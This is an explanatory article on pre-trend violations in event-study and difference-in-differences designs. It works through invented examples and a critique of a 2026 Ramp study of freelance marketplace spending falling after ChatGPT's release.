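# Pre-trend violations in event studies of AI and firm spending, and when a drop after the shock is credible

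## How an event study compares more and less exposed firms

An event study estimates how a sudden change, or shock, affected an outcome that researchers observe repeatedly, such as a firm's quarterly spending. The researchers group firms by how strongly the shock could affect them. A regression then estimates, for each period before and after the shock, how much the gap between the groups differs from its level in a chosen pre-shock period. (Finance uses the same name for a different method, used to study stock returns around an announcement.) The event study is a form of difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call difference-in-differences arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that seeks causal answers without an experiment.

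In a textbook event study, some units receive a treatment and others do not. For example, one state raises its minimum wage, a neighbouring state does not, and employment in the neighbour is used to estimate what would have happened without the rise. ChatGPT's launch has no such comparison group, because OpenAI released it to the public on November 30, 2022, and practically any firm could try it the same week. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) treats the launch as an outside shock to online labour markets because it was sudden and its success was largely unexpected. That argument helps with timing, but it does not identify a group of firms that the shock left unaffected.

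So researchers compare degrees of exposure instead. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, describe David Card's study of a rise in the US federal minimum wage, which applied in every state. Card related the change in each state's teenage employment to the share of its teenagers who had earned less than the new minimum beforehand. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, discuss several such "exposure designs", including one on the arrival of Medicare, the US insurance programme for the elderly, which mattered less in states where many people already had private cover. For generative AI, a natural measure of exposure is how much work that AI could replace a firm was buying before the launch. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, ranks firms by the share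 of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork in the second quarter of 2022.

### Four quarters by hand

This example uses invented numbers for two groups of firms. Each entry is a group's average share of spending that goes to freelance marketplaces, and the shock occurs between quarters 2 and 3.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure firms | 21% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
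| Low-exposure firms | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 16 | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Gap minus its quarter 2 level | +1 | 0 | −4 | −8 |

From quarter 2 to quarter 4 the high-exposure firms cut their freelance share by 9 percentage points. It would be rash to credit all of that to ChatGPT, since a weak economy or a general turn away from outside contractors could also have lowered it. The low-exposure firms lived through the same economy, and their share fell by 1 point. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the difference-in-differences:

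(11 − 20) − (4 − 5) = −9 + 1 = −8 percentage points.

The same number comes from the row of gaps, which shrank from 15 points to 7.

An event study repeats this subtraction for every quarter and reports each result separately, as the coefficients in the last row of the table. Each quarter's gap is measured relative to the gap in quarter 2, the baseline, so the coefficient for quarter 2 is zero by construction. Unlike the single figure of −8, the coefficients show that half of the drop came in the first quarter after the shock and that the gap was one point wider in quarter 1 than in quarter 2.

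The choice of baseline changes the size of the coefficients but not their pattern over time. With quarter 1 as the baseline, the coefficients are 0, −1, −5 and −9. If the baseline is instead the average of the first two quarters, much as Stevens uses the first half of 2022, they are +0.5, −0.5, −4.5 and −8.5. The headline drop ranges from 8 to 9 points depending on the baseline, and an unusual baseline quarter would shift every other coefficient up or down by the same amount.

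### The regression

With thousands of firms, researchers obtain these numbers from a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \sum_{s \neq b} \beta_s \,(H_i \times Q_{st}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the freelance share of firm $i$ in quarter $t$. $H_i$ equals 1 for a high-exposure firm and 0 for a low-exposure firm. $Q_{st}$ equals 1 when the observation comes from quarter $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the baseline quarter.

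The firm effect $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each firm. It removes anything about the firm that doesn't change over time, such as a business model that has always relied on freelancers. The quarter effect $\gamma_t$ is a separate constant for each quarter, and it removes anything that moves all firms' shares by the same amount at the same time. The coefficients of interest, $\beta_s$, are on the exposure-by-quarter terms, with one for each quarter except the baseline. The error term $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining firm-specific noise.

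In the example, the firm effects average 20 in the high group and 5 in the low group, the quarter effects are 0, 0, −1 and −1, and the coefficients are +1, 0, −4 and −8. These values reproduce all eight entries in the table exactly. For instance, the high group's quarter 4 average is 20 − 1 − 8 = 11. Rambachan and Roth (2022) note in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* that when every firm appears in every period, the regression's coefficients equal the differences-in-differences computed by hand.

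The regression must leave out one quarter because the firm effects already account for the usual gap between more and less exposed firms. It can estimate only how that gap changes relative to the omitted quarter. Abadie and colleagues advise researchers to choose this quarter deliberately, since regression software otherwise drops one automatically. With more than two exposure groups, each group above the lowest gets its own series of coefficients.

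Neither set of constants removes a change that affects one group more than the other in a particular quarter. The method can detect the effect of ChatGPT only if it is such a change. But the same coefficient also picks up other changes of this kind, such as a slump in an industry that happens to hire many freelancers.

### Parallel trends and no anticipation

To read the drop as an effect of the shock, one has to assume that no such rival change occurred. This is the parallel trends assumption: without the shock, the gap between the exposure groups would have stayed at its baseline level. If $Y_{it}(0)$ stands for the freelance share that firm $i$ would have had in a world without ChatGPT, the assumption requires, for each quarter $t$ after the shock,

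$$E[Y_{it}(0) - Y_{ib}(0) \mid \text{high}] = E[Y_{it}(0) - Y_{ib}(0) \mid \text{low}]$$

where $E$ denotes an average over the firms in the group. The groups may differ as much as they like in level. They must share the same change. Nobody can check this directly after November 2022, because no firm in either group went on living in the world without ChatGPT.

Callaway (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, gives the usual justification for parallel trends. The assumption holds if a firm's outcome without the shock is the sum of a fixed firm level, a movement common to all firms in that period, and noise unrelated to the firm's group. Callaway says the weak point is the assumption that these parts add up, because economic theory often gives no reason why they should add rather than, say, multiply.

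In the example, freelance spending at the low-exposure firms fell from 5% to 4%, a drop of one point but also of one fifth. If it would have shrunk by a fifth everywhere without ChatGPT, the high-exposure firms would have gone from 20% to 16%, and the gap would have closed by 3 points without any effect of AI. That would leave only 5 of the 8 points to explain. Abadie and colleagues stress that, in general, parallel trends in logarithms (that is, in proportional terms) rule out parallel trends in levels. The problem is worse when groups are chosen for their very different freelance shares, because equal proportional changes then produce very unequal changes in percentage points.

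The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that firms did not change their behaviour before the shock in expectation of it. If the exposed firms had begun to let freelancers go in the summer of 2022 to prepare for a chatbot, the baseline would already contain part of the effect. The assumption looks fairly safe for ChatGPT, because few people foresaw the reception it got.

### The causal effect and the untreated movement

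Rambachan and Roth put these ideas into one line, which is the most useful piece of algebra in the subject. Setting sampling error aside, each coefficient is the sum of two parts:

$$\beta_s = \tau_s + \delta_s, \qquad \tau_s = 0 \text{ for every } s \text{ before the shock}$$

The first part, $\tau_s$, is the causal effect of the shock on the gap in period $s$. The second, $\delta_s$, is the untreated movement of the gap, which is how far the gap would have moved from its baseline level without the shock. The no-anticipation assumption makes $\tau_s$ zero before the shock, and the parallel trends assumption makes $\delta_s$ zero after it.

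Only the coefficients from before the shock show the untreated movement by itself, which is why researchers examine them so closely. The +1 in quarter 1 of the example cannot be an effect of ChatGPT, which did not yet exist. The gap moved by one point for some other reason (or, with real data, chance may have made it appear to move).

After the shock, the table shows only the sum of two unknowns, the effect and the untreated movement. The −8 in quarter 4 could be an effect of −8 with no untreated movement. If the one-point narrowing between quarters 1 and 2 would have continued at the same pace without the shock, the untreated movement by quarter 4 is −2 and the effect is −6. An effect of zero and an untreated movement of −8 fits the table just as well. A reader may have good reason to find that last reading far-fetched, but the reason has to come from outside the table.

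A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Ablay, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *When Does N Buy Precision?* that a shock common to all firms happens only once in a period, so another firm adds variation between firms but not another instance of the shock. ChatGPT launched only once, so data on ten thousand more firms would make the estimate of −8 more precise but wouldn't show how much of it was caused by the launch and how much would have occurred without it.

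What the pre-shock coefficients can show depends on which version of parallel trends the researcher assumes. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) distinguishes an assumption that restricts only the post-treatment periods from one that covers all periods. Under the all-periods version, any pre-shock quarter can serve as the baseline, and the +1 in quarter 1 is evidence against the assumption if it is more than noise. The narrower version does not restrict how the gap reached its quarter 2 level, so the +1 does not contradict it. The causal claim needs only the narrower version, but a researcher who relies on it alone has to explain why a gap that was moving before the baseline would have stayed constant afterwards without the shock. That explanation will depend on whether the earlier movement was, for instance, a steady drift or a single odd quarter.

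### A relative effect, not a total one

Suppose that parallel trends does hold, and the whole −8 is causal. It is still not the effect of ChatGPT on the high-exposure firms, because the low-exposure firms had ChatGPT too. Bonander (2026), in *Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata*, gives a short derivation. Let $c$ be the change that both groups would have seen without the shock, and let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_L$ be the effects of the shock on the high and the low group. The high group's observed change is $c + \tau_H$ and the low group's is $c + \tau_L$. Subtract one from the other, and $c$ drops out:

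$$(c + \tau_H) - (c + \tau_L) = \tau_H - \tau_L$$

The comparison identifies only the difference between the two effects, not the size of either one. The observed changes of −9 and −1 in the example are consistent with all of the following (figures in percentage points, again invented).

| Change without ChatGPT, both groups | Effect on high-exposure firms | Effect on low-exposure firms | Difference |
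|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −12 | −4 | −8 |
| 0 | −9 | −1 | −8 |
| −1 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| −4 | −5 | +3 | −8 |

This comparison can't show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered freelance spending at low-exposure firms, or how it affected freelance spending as a whole, which is probably what most readers of such a study want to know. The quarter effect removes everything common to all firms, including any effect ChatGPT had on all of them equally. A coefficient of zero could mean that ChatGPT changed nothing, or that it cut every firm's freelance share by the same 4 percentage points.

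Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024), in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences*, work out the theory for events that reach every unit. Under no anticipation and parallel trends, the estimate equals the difference between the event's effects on the more and less exposed groups. It equals the effect on the more exposed group only if the event left the less exposed group unaffected. That condition is reasonable in one of their examples, in which Chinese regulators barred bonds rated below AAA from use as collateral. AAA bonds kept their status and AA− bonds were already ineligible, so both make a fair comparison group for the bonds in between. Another example compares counties with strong and weak social ties in China's Great Famine. There the condition would mean that the famine did no harm in one set of counties, which Xu and colleagues call implausible. The condition is also doubtful in the payments study.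 Stevens includes only firms that were already paying freelance marketplaces in early 2022, so even the least exposed had some freelance work that a chatbot might replace. If they replaced some of it, the relative effect understates the fall among the most exposed.

Bonander shows how to recover each group's own effect by combining the difference between groups with an outside estimate of the average effect on all firms. For ChatGPT, though, estimating that average would require a comparison group of firms the shock did not reach, and researchers don't have one.

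Even if ChatGPT caused the 8-point difference between high- and low-exposure firms, larger freelance budgets may not be the reason for it. High-exposure firms may be younger or more at ease with software, and they might have responded more strongly to ChatGPT even with the same freelance share as everyone else. Attributing the difference to the budget requires what Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends, an assumption about how firms would have responded at levels of exposure they did not have. The pre-shock coefficients cannot be used to test this assumption. They come from a time when no firm was responding to ChatGPT, so they would look the same whether or not the assumption held.

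## The test case: freelance spending after ChatGPT

Ramp is a US company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for other firms. Its records show what those firms buy, from whom and when, so they are useful for studying a switch from freelancers to AI. In January 2026 Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, published a study of that switch, which found a very large drop in freelance spending among the firms that had relied on freelancers most. It also found that the same firms' freelance spending had been unusually high in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release.

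Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, the company's February 2026 summary of the study, explains why it makes sense to look at freelancers first. A firm can stop using them by letting a contract lapse, without severance pay or a personnel process. They also tend to do well-defined tasks that language models do well, such as writing a blog post or fixing some code. Any effect would take years to show in the workforce as a whole, which includes people such as nurses and construction workers.

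Stevens builds on a natural experiment in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024), which examined about 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing, engineering and software work had fallen 21% more than posts for data entry, audio and video work. This comparison between kinds of work can show that clients posted fewer writing jobs, but not whether those clients started paying an AI company. Payments data can show the same firm's spending on both freelancers and AI.

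### What the study measures

The data cover 17 quarters, from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. For each firm and quarter, the two outcomes are the share of total spending paid to online labour marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and the share paid to leading AI model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Stevens follows only firms that were already paying a marketplace in early 2022.

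Stevens splits these firms into exposure quartiles by their freelance share in the second quarter of 2022 and compares each higher quartile with the lowest. Stevens also uses freelance share as the outcome, which is unusual for a variable that defines the exposure groups.

A firm's freelance share can fall because it spends less on freelancers or because its total spending grows. For example, if a hypothetical firm spends $20,000 of its $100,000 quarterly budget on freelancers, then expands its budget to $400,000 without changing its freelance spending, its freelance share falls from 20% to 5%. Ramp's customers may have grown in this way. *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp's payments to employment records for 21,559 firms and found that the heaviest buyers of AI had about 10% more staff over the two years after they adopted it than comparable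 firms that had not yet done so. However, Ramp's summary also reports that more than half of the businesses using freelancers in 2022 have stopped entirely, which growth alone cannot explain.

Marketplace payments also cover only part of freelance work. A reader of the newsletter version of the summary, *AI's First Substitution*, objected that marketplaces handle low-priced work, and that most companies the reader knew had hired more contractors and freelancers over the past two years, typically for ongoing work. This is an anecdote, but the measure does miss direct payments. If a firm meets a designer on Upwork and later pays her directly, its marketplace share looks the same as if it had replaced her with a chatbot.

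Ramp's customers are also unrepresentative of American businesses. Kharazian and her coauthors say their linked sample probably leans towards technology-minded firms and office work, and Stevens draws on the same customer base.

### The results

The freelance marketplaces' share of all firm spending in the data fell from 0.66% in the fourth quarter of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85%.

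AI companies therefore gained more than five times what the marketplaces lost. Even if firms had moved every dollar they cut from marketplace freelancers to AI, that money would have covered less than a fifth of their new AI spending.

The event study gives much larger estimates for freelance spending. The freelance share fell by about 15 percentage points in the most exposed quartile and by about 2 points in the next quartile, both relative to the least exposed quartile. The effects built up gradually. By the third quarter of 2025, the most exposed firms had also raised their AI share by 0.8 points more than the least exposed firms.

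The overall share of 0.66% and the 15-point fall are based on different ways of counting firms. A share cannot go below zero, so unless the lowest quartile's share rose, the top quartile's must have started at about 15% or more. If a quarter of the firms averaged 15%, the average across all firms would be nearly 4% even if no other firm hired a freelancer. The 0.66% must therefore either give more weight to firms with big budgets or cover a wider set of firms. In both cases, the 15-point fall describes a minority of firms that relied heavily on freelance marketplaces and probably account for little of the total spending.

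The AI figures also suggest that the comparison group was buying AI. AI's share of all spending rose by 2.85 points, but it rose only 0.8 points more at the most exposed firms than at the least exposed. Although the weighting problem applies here too, the most likely explanation is that most of the rise was common to every group. In that case, the 0.8 points measures only the additional rise among heavy users of freelancers.

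### Three cents on the dollar

Stevens combines the two responses into a rate of substitution. Among the most exposed firms, each $1 decline in freelance spending came with about $0.03 of additional AI spending. He interprets this as an order-of-magnitude cost saving, since the AI seems to do the same work for a small fraction of the price.

The headline figures imply a higher rate of about five cents on the dollar, since AI spending rose 0.8 points while freelance spending fell 15 points. At three cents, a 15-point drop would go with a rise in AI spending of only 0.45 points. The rates may differ because AI spending rose later than freelance spending fell, which would make the average over all the quarters lower than the final quarter's rate. The stated savings do not quite match the three-cent rate either. At that rate, AI costs one thirty-third as much, whereas Stevens puts the saving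 at 20 to 25 times and Ramp at roughly 25 times. The headline figures imply about 19 times.

These differences are small compared with the gap between exposure groups in Ramp's summary. Firms in what it calls the middle-exposure group spent $0.30 on AI for every dollar they saved on freelancers, ten times the rate in the top group. Ramp suggests that the true number lies between the two.

The rate depends heavily on how much of the freelance drop AI caused, because it is calculated by dividing by that drop. If ChatGPT caused only 5 of the 15 points but all of the 0.8-point rise in AI spending, the rate would be 16 cents. Attributing too much of the drop to AI would therefore make AI look cheaper than it is.

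Calling the rest a saving also requires an assumption. A firm's spending shares always add up to 100%, so when one falls by 15 points, others must rise by 15 in total. AI providers account for 0.8 of those points, and the marketplace and AI shares don't show where the other 14.2 went. Other spending may have grown once the freelancers' work became cheap. The firm may also have hired a contractor directly to do the work the marketplace freelancer used to do, in which case it saved nothing.

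### The high quarter before the shock

Stevens reports that freelance spending at the most exposed firms, relative to the least exposed, was higher in the fourth quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022, and that the difference was statistically significant. ChatGPT could not have caused this difference because it was not released until November 2022. Whatever did cause it might also have affected relative spending after the release.

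Stevens acknowledges the problem but argues that the result is still credible because the later drop is much larger than the difference in late 2021 and it persists.

The argument from size depends on how the drop after the shock compares with the difference in the fourth quarter of 2021. Stevens states the size of the drop but shows the earlier difference only in a chart. A drop of 15 points would be much larger than an earlier difference of 1 point, but it would be less convincing if the earlier difference were 7 points. Methods for bounding the bias make this comparison precise. The argument from persistence doesn't require the earlier figure, but it counts only against causes that would have faded by themselves.

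The study has very little pre-shock data to settle the matter. It begins in the third quarter of 2021 and uses the first two quarters of 2022 as the baseline. That leaves only the third and fourth quarters of 2021 for checking whether the gap was stable, and in one of them it was not. The pre-shock window also contains only one fourth quarter, so if heavy users of freelancers always spend more on them towards the end of the year, that pattern would look the same in these data as a one-off surge.

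The headline fall in the overall share, from 0.66% to 0.14%, also starts from the fourth quarter of 2021, even though Stevens has data for the quarter before. The heaviest users of freelancers were spending unusually large amounts in that fourth quarter, and if their spending raised the overall share too, the fall starts from a temporary high. But only an enormous surge could account for most of a fall of nearly four fifths, so the high starting point is more likely to have exaggerated the decline than to have created it.

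Demirci and colleagues found that posts in three job categories, including social media marketing, had not moved in parallel with the others before the launch, so they dropped those categories from the main analysis. They report that leaving them out makes no significant difference to the estimates. Stevens can't drop the group with the odd quarter because his main result depends on that group.

Ramp's summary includes the fall in the freelance share and the three cents on the dollar, but omits the caveat that the most exposed firms' spending was unusually high in the fourth quarter of 2021. Kharazian and colleagues have since given this kind of evidence more prominence, calling the paths before adoption "central diagnostics" in their June 2026 study. Firms that adopted AI had already been growing faster than firms that never did, so the researchers prefer to compare them with firms that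 adopted later.

### When the shock happened

Stevens dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022. OpenAI released it on November 30, the date that Demirci and colleagues use. Both dates fall in the fourth quarter, so the last quarter before the shock is the third. But Stevens treats the second quarter as the last one before the shock and counts effects from the third.

| Quarter | Role in the study | Was ChatGPT available? |
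|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | Before the shock | No |
| Q4 2021 | Before the shock; top group unusually high | No |
| Q1 2022 | Baseline | No |
| Q2 2022 | Baseline; sets the exposure groups | No |
| Q3 2022 | First quarter of effects | No |
| Q4 2022 | Effects | Only for the last 32 days |
| Q1 2023 to Q3 2025 | Effects | Yes |

The third quarter of 2022 ended two months before the release, so its coefficient is pre-shock evidence. That gives the study three quarters in which the true effect of ChatGPT must be zero. If the gap was still at its baseline level that summer, the case for a causal drop would be stronger. If it had already begun to close, some of what Stevens counts as the effect started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Stevens does not state this coefficient in the text either, though it would be valuable because it comes from the first quarter after the firms were ranked.

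The fourth quarter of 2022 is also mostly before the shock, so the first full quarter with ChatGPT available is the first of 2023. Payments to AI companies would be expected to lag further, because OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and a firm could replace a freelancer with it in December 2022 without paying anyone. A drop in freelance spending some time before a rise in AI spending would therefore not count against the study. An early rise in AI spending would be harder to explain. Stevens describes the rise in AI spending as significant in 2025 in one passage and, for the top group, as significant in all time periods in another. If "all" includes the third quarter of 2022, ChatGPT was not the reason for the rise.

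### The printed equation and the quartile labels

The regression equation printed in the paper includes exposure terms only for the quarters from the supposed shock onwards. It has none for 2021, although Stevens reports a result for the fourth quarter of that year. Presumably he estimated a fuller equation than the one he printed. (The printed version also has an indicator that tests the wrong index, which looks like a typing error.)

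The shorter equation has no terms for the earlier quarters, so if he did use it for the headline drop, he measured each later gap against the average of all four pre-shock quarters, including the high one, rather than against the first half of 2022. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap between the top and bottom groups was 24 points in the fourth quarter of 2021, 20 points in each of the other three pre-shock quarters, and 5 points at the end. The drop would be 15 points measured from the first half of 2022, but 16 points measured from the four-quarter average of 21. The high quarter would then have inflated the drop that Stevens compares it with.

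The exposure group labels are also unclear. The lowest quartile is the comparison group, but it also has its own reported result. Both cannot be true within one regression, because a comparison group, like the baseline quarter, has no coefficient. Either the labels change meaning between passages or some estimates use a different comparison group. Stevens says the 0.8 points for AI spending is relative to the lowest quartile, and the 15-point drop probably is too.

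## What a pre-period difference can be, and how each kind biases the drop

Stevens's baseline is the first half of 2022, so the high quarter in late 2021 does not directly enter the estimate for 2025. But whatever caused that high quarter may also have distorted the baseline or kept moving the gap after ChatGPT's release, and either would make the estimated drop wrong.

The high coefficient in the fourth quarter of 2021 could have come from a spike, a drift, anticipation of the shock, or a change in what Ramp's records cover. Depending on the cause, anywhere from none to all of the 15-point drop could be error.

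### A spike

A spike is one or a few unusual quarters, after which the gap returns to its earlier level. Suppose several heavy users of freelancers rebuilt their websites in the autumn of 2021 and paid for the work through Upwork. Their freelance share jumps and then falls back in January. If the gap is back to normal before the baseline begins, a spike of any size leaves the later coefficients unbiased, and the 15-point drop needs no correction.

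A spike of $k$ points in one quarter of an $n$-quarter baseline raises the baseline average by $k/n$ and lowers every later coefficient by the same amount. For example, a 3-point spike in a three-quarter baseline creates a false drop of 1 point. The false drop never fades, because the regression compares every later quarter with the same inflated baseline.

Such a spike would show up in the pre-shock coefficients. In the three-quarter example, the spike quarter has a coefficient of +2, while the other two baseline quarters, and any ordinary quarter before the baseline, have −1. A researcher who sees one high quarter surrounded by equally low ones should suspect that the spike has raised the baseline.

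Stevens's baseline leaves out the fourth quarter of 2021, but a spike in that quarter can carry over into the next, since firms often pay in January for work done in December. Suppose the gap was 6 points too high in the fourth quarter, 2 points too high in the first quarter of 2022, and normal in the second. The baseline averages the two 2022 quarters, so it would be 1 point too high. The later drop would then be overstated by 1 point, and the spike would look like 5 points instead of 6. Comparing the two 2022 quarters with each other would reveal the carryover.

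If the high quarter was seasonal, the coefficients would rise every fourth quarter and then fall back. Those for the fourth quarters of 2022, 2023 and 2024 would also be too high, making the drop look smaller in those quarters than it was. Stevens guards against seasonal effects in a separate comparison of firms' freelance shares, which compares the second quarter of 2025 with the second quarter of 2022. The event study's headline figure, however, compares a third quarter with the average of a first and a second quarter. If heavy users' third quarters usually run one point below the first half of the year, one point of the drop is seasonal.

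### A drift

A drift is a gap that keeps moving in one direction. For example, heavy users of freelancers might be young firms that hire employees as they grow. Their freelance share would then have kept falling relative to other firms' even without ChatGPT, and the bias would grow every quarter.

It would grow a long way in this study, because the early quarter is close to the baseline and the headline quarter is far from it. The midpoint of the baseline falls between the first and second quarters of 2022. The fourth quarter of 2021 lies 1.5 quarters before that midpoint, and the third quarter of 2025 lies 13.5 quarters after it. If the gap moved along a straight line, it would have ended up nine times as far below its baseline level as it had once been above it:

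$$\delta_{\text{Q3 2025}} = -\frac{13.5}{1.5} \times \delta_{\text{Q4 2021}} = -9 \times \delta_{\text{Q4 2021}}$$

Under a straight-line drift, an early difference of 1.7 points would be enough to produce the whole 15-point drop without any effect of AI. The drop would then be about nine times as large as the early difference, so Stevens's observation that it is much larger doesn't rule out such a drift.

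The table compares two cases, a spike followed by a real effect of AI and a straight drift with no effect. The numbers are invented, except the drop at the end of both columns, which Stevens reports.

| Coefficient, in percentage points | Spike, then an effect of AI | Straight drift, no effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 0 | +2.8 |
| Q4 2021 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Q1 2022 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Q2 2022 | 0 | −0.6 |
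| Q3 2022 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Q3 2025 | −15 | −15 |

The two columns match on the only early quarter that Stevens discusses. Among the quarters before ChatGPT, they differ most on the third quarter of 2021. The gap then should be higher than in the fourth quarter if it was drifting down, but ordinary if the fourth quarter was a spike. The third quarter of 2022 offers another check, though the way Stevens ranked the firms complicates it.

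Stevens singles out the fourth quarter of 2021 as significantly high and does not mention the third. This is slight evidence of a spike in the fourth quarter, since it would have been odd to leave out the third if it had been higher still. The evidence is only slight because Stevens includes firms that spent at least $2,500 a month in two consecutive months of 2021, so a firm could have started using Ramp as late as November and have no third-quarter data. The third-quarter coefficient therefore probably rests on fewer firms, and a large but noisy estimate can easily miss statistical significance.

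Researchers who suspect a drift often extend the pre-shock line past the shock and subtract it. Rambachan and Roth note that this is valid if the difference in trends is exactly linear. Here, a line estimated from a few early quarters would have to extend for more than three years, and the ninefold multiplier would also apply to any error in the early coefficient. If sampling error put that coefficient half a point too high, the extended line would be 4.5 points too low by the third quarter of 2025.

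A straight-line drift is also limited because a firm's share can't fall below zero. If the most exposed firms averaged 20% in the baseline and the least exposed firms' share stayed flat, the gap could fall by at most 20 points. An early difference of 3 points would put the straight line at −27, which is impossible. A larger early difference therefore counts against an exactly straight drift.

An early difference that is too large for a straight-line drift can still fit a drift that slows as the share approaches zero. Suppose the most exposed firms' share falls by the same proportion every quarter. To get from 20% to 5% in 13.5 quarters, it has to lose just under a tenth of its value each quarter. At that rate, the share would have been about 23.3% in the fourth quarter of 2021, an early difference of 3.3 points. The multiplier is then about 4.5, half what it was on the straight line.

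Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) argue that any difference-in-differences paper should explain why its groups started at different levels and why the reason would not also affect their trends. They say the paper should also justify its functional form, which here means the choice between measuring changes in points and in proportions. Stevens's groups differ in level by design, and the reason some firms relied heavily on freelancers could well have affected how long they kept doing so.

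### Anticipation

Firms might also have changed their spending before the shock because they expected it. The no-anticipation assumption rules this out. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation*, point out that the assumption seems to hold automatically, since causes come before their effects in standard causal models. But a belief that something like ChatGPT was coming could still have affected spending before the shock.

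Anticipation and a violation of parallel trends are different but look the same in the data. Sun and Shapiro illustrate this in *Confounds and Pre-trend Testing* with one hypothetical chart that fits both. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, show how much an estimate can depend on which one a researcher assumes. They studied US states that capped punitive damages, which lowers doctors' legal liability. The number of doctors rose in these states well before the caps came in. The conventional reading is that states adopted caps because of the rise, or for reasons connected with it, but doctors may have acted early because newspapers had discussed the reforms years ahead. Malani and Reif estimated that caps raised the supply of doctors by 1.1% when they ignored anticipation, and by 1.5% to 2.6% when they allowed for it.

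The estimate rose because early movers had contaminated the baseline. Some of the extra doctors were already there before the caps, so the comparison of before and after missed them. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives the general formula. Write $\varphi_b$ for the effect that anticipation had already had on the gap in the baseline. In the notation used earlier,

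$$\tau_s = \beta_s + \varphi_b - \delta_s$$

Anticipation enters only through the baseline, so it shifts the estimate for every later quarter by the same amount. The untreated movement $\delta_s$ can build up from quarter to quarter. Even when the two are indistinguishable before the shock, they can therefore bias the estimates very differently years after it.

Suppose the gap in the fourth quarter of 2021 was normal, and the most exposed firms had cut their freelance share by 1.7 points by the first half of 2022 because they expected AI to do the work. The early coefficient would be +1.7 because the baseline was low. The true effect in 2025 would be −15 − 1.7 = −16.7 points, so the study would understate it. An early difference of 1.7 points is therefore consistent with a true drop of 16.7 points under anticipation, 15 under a spike and zero under a straight drift.

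Anticipation can also push the other way. Malani and Reif cite landowners who killed endangered species on their land because they expected a law against developing the animals' habitat. The law was meant to preserve the species, so anticipating it had the opposite effect from the law itself. The equivalent for freelancers would be firms buying extra freelance work in late 2021 because they expected AI to replace it. That makes little sense, because a firm that expects a cheap substitute has a reason to put off buying.

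Spending dips before a shock if buyers put off purchases until after it. The US government enacted Medicare Part D, which covers prescription drugs for older people, in December 2003, but coverage began only in January 2006, so patients could save money by delaying prescriptions until then. Fenaroli compares people aged 65 to 70 with people aged 60 to 64 and asks how badly parallel trends would have to fail before the data no longer showed that Part D raised drug spending. Assuming no anticipation, the violation after the start would have to be about 1.97 times the largest one before it. With plausible amounts of anticipation, this breakdown value falls to between about 1 and 1.6, because the dip before the start makes the later rise look too big.

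Fenaroli's method allows for both assumptions failing at once. In a hypothetical example, the gap narrows by 2 points just before the shock and by another 6 points in the first quarter after it. Any violation of parallel trends in that quarter is assumed to be no larger than the one before the shock.

- If none of the earlier 2 points was anticipation, all of it was a violation. The untreated gap could then have moved by up to 2 points in either direction after the shock, and the effect lies between −8 and −4.
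- If 1 point was anticipation, the baseline hides 1 point of the effect, which moves the estimate to −7. The remaining 1-point violation gives a range from −8 to −6.
- If both points were anticipation, no violation remains, and the effect is exactly −8.

A researcher who can show that at least half of the early movement was anticipation may therefore report −8 to −6, a narrower range than the one that allows only for violations of parallel trends. The range is narrower because anticipation explains movement that would otherwise be attributed to a violation, even though allowing a second assumption to fail usually makes a conclusion less certain.

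That gain depends on evidence that people anticipated the shock. Malani and Reif consider anticipation a reasonable diagnosis when people look ahead, have information about the coming treatment, and benefit from acting before it arrives. Firms look ahead, but ChatGPT came without the two-year notice that Medicare patients had. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2021, so a few firms might have expected something like ChatGPT. Even those firms had little to gain from acting early, since they could drop freelancers just as easily once the replacement worked.

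Anticipation is thus the least likely of the four explanations for the high quarter, and in its plausible form it would mean that the 15-point drop understates the effect. It would be a much more serious concern in a study of a later AI model, because after 2022 firms had good reason to expect new models.

### Choosing the baseline quarters

Choosing a better baseline may not avoid these problems. The table uses invented disturbances to show how many points different baselines would falsely add to the drop in the third quarter of 2025. A minus sign means the baseline hides part of a real drop.

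| Baseline | 3-point spike in Q4 2021 | Drift of 1.1 points a quarter | 2-point anticipatory cut in Q1 and Q2 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 0 | 14.4 | −2 |
| Q1–Q2 2022 | 0 | 15.0 | −2 |
| Q4 2021–Q2 2022 | 1 | 15.6 | −1.3 |
| Q3 2021–Q2 2022 | 0.8 | 16.1 | −1 |
| Q3 2021 | 0 | 17.8 | 0 |

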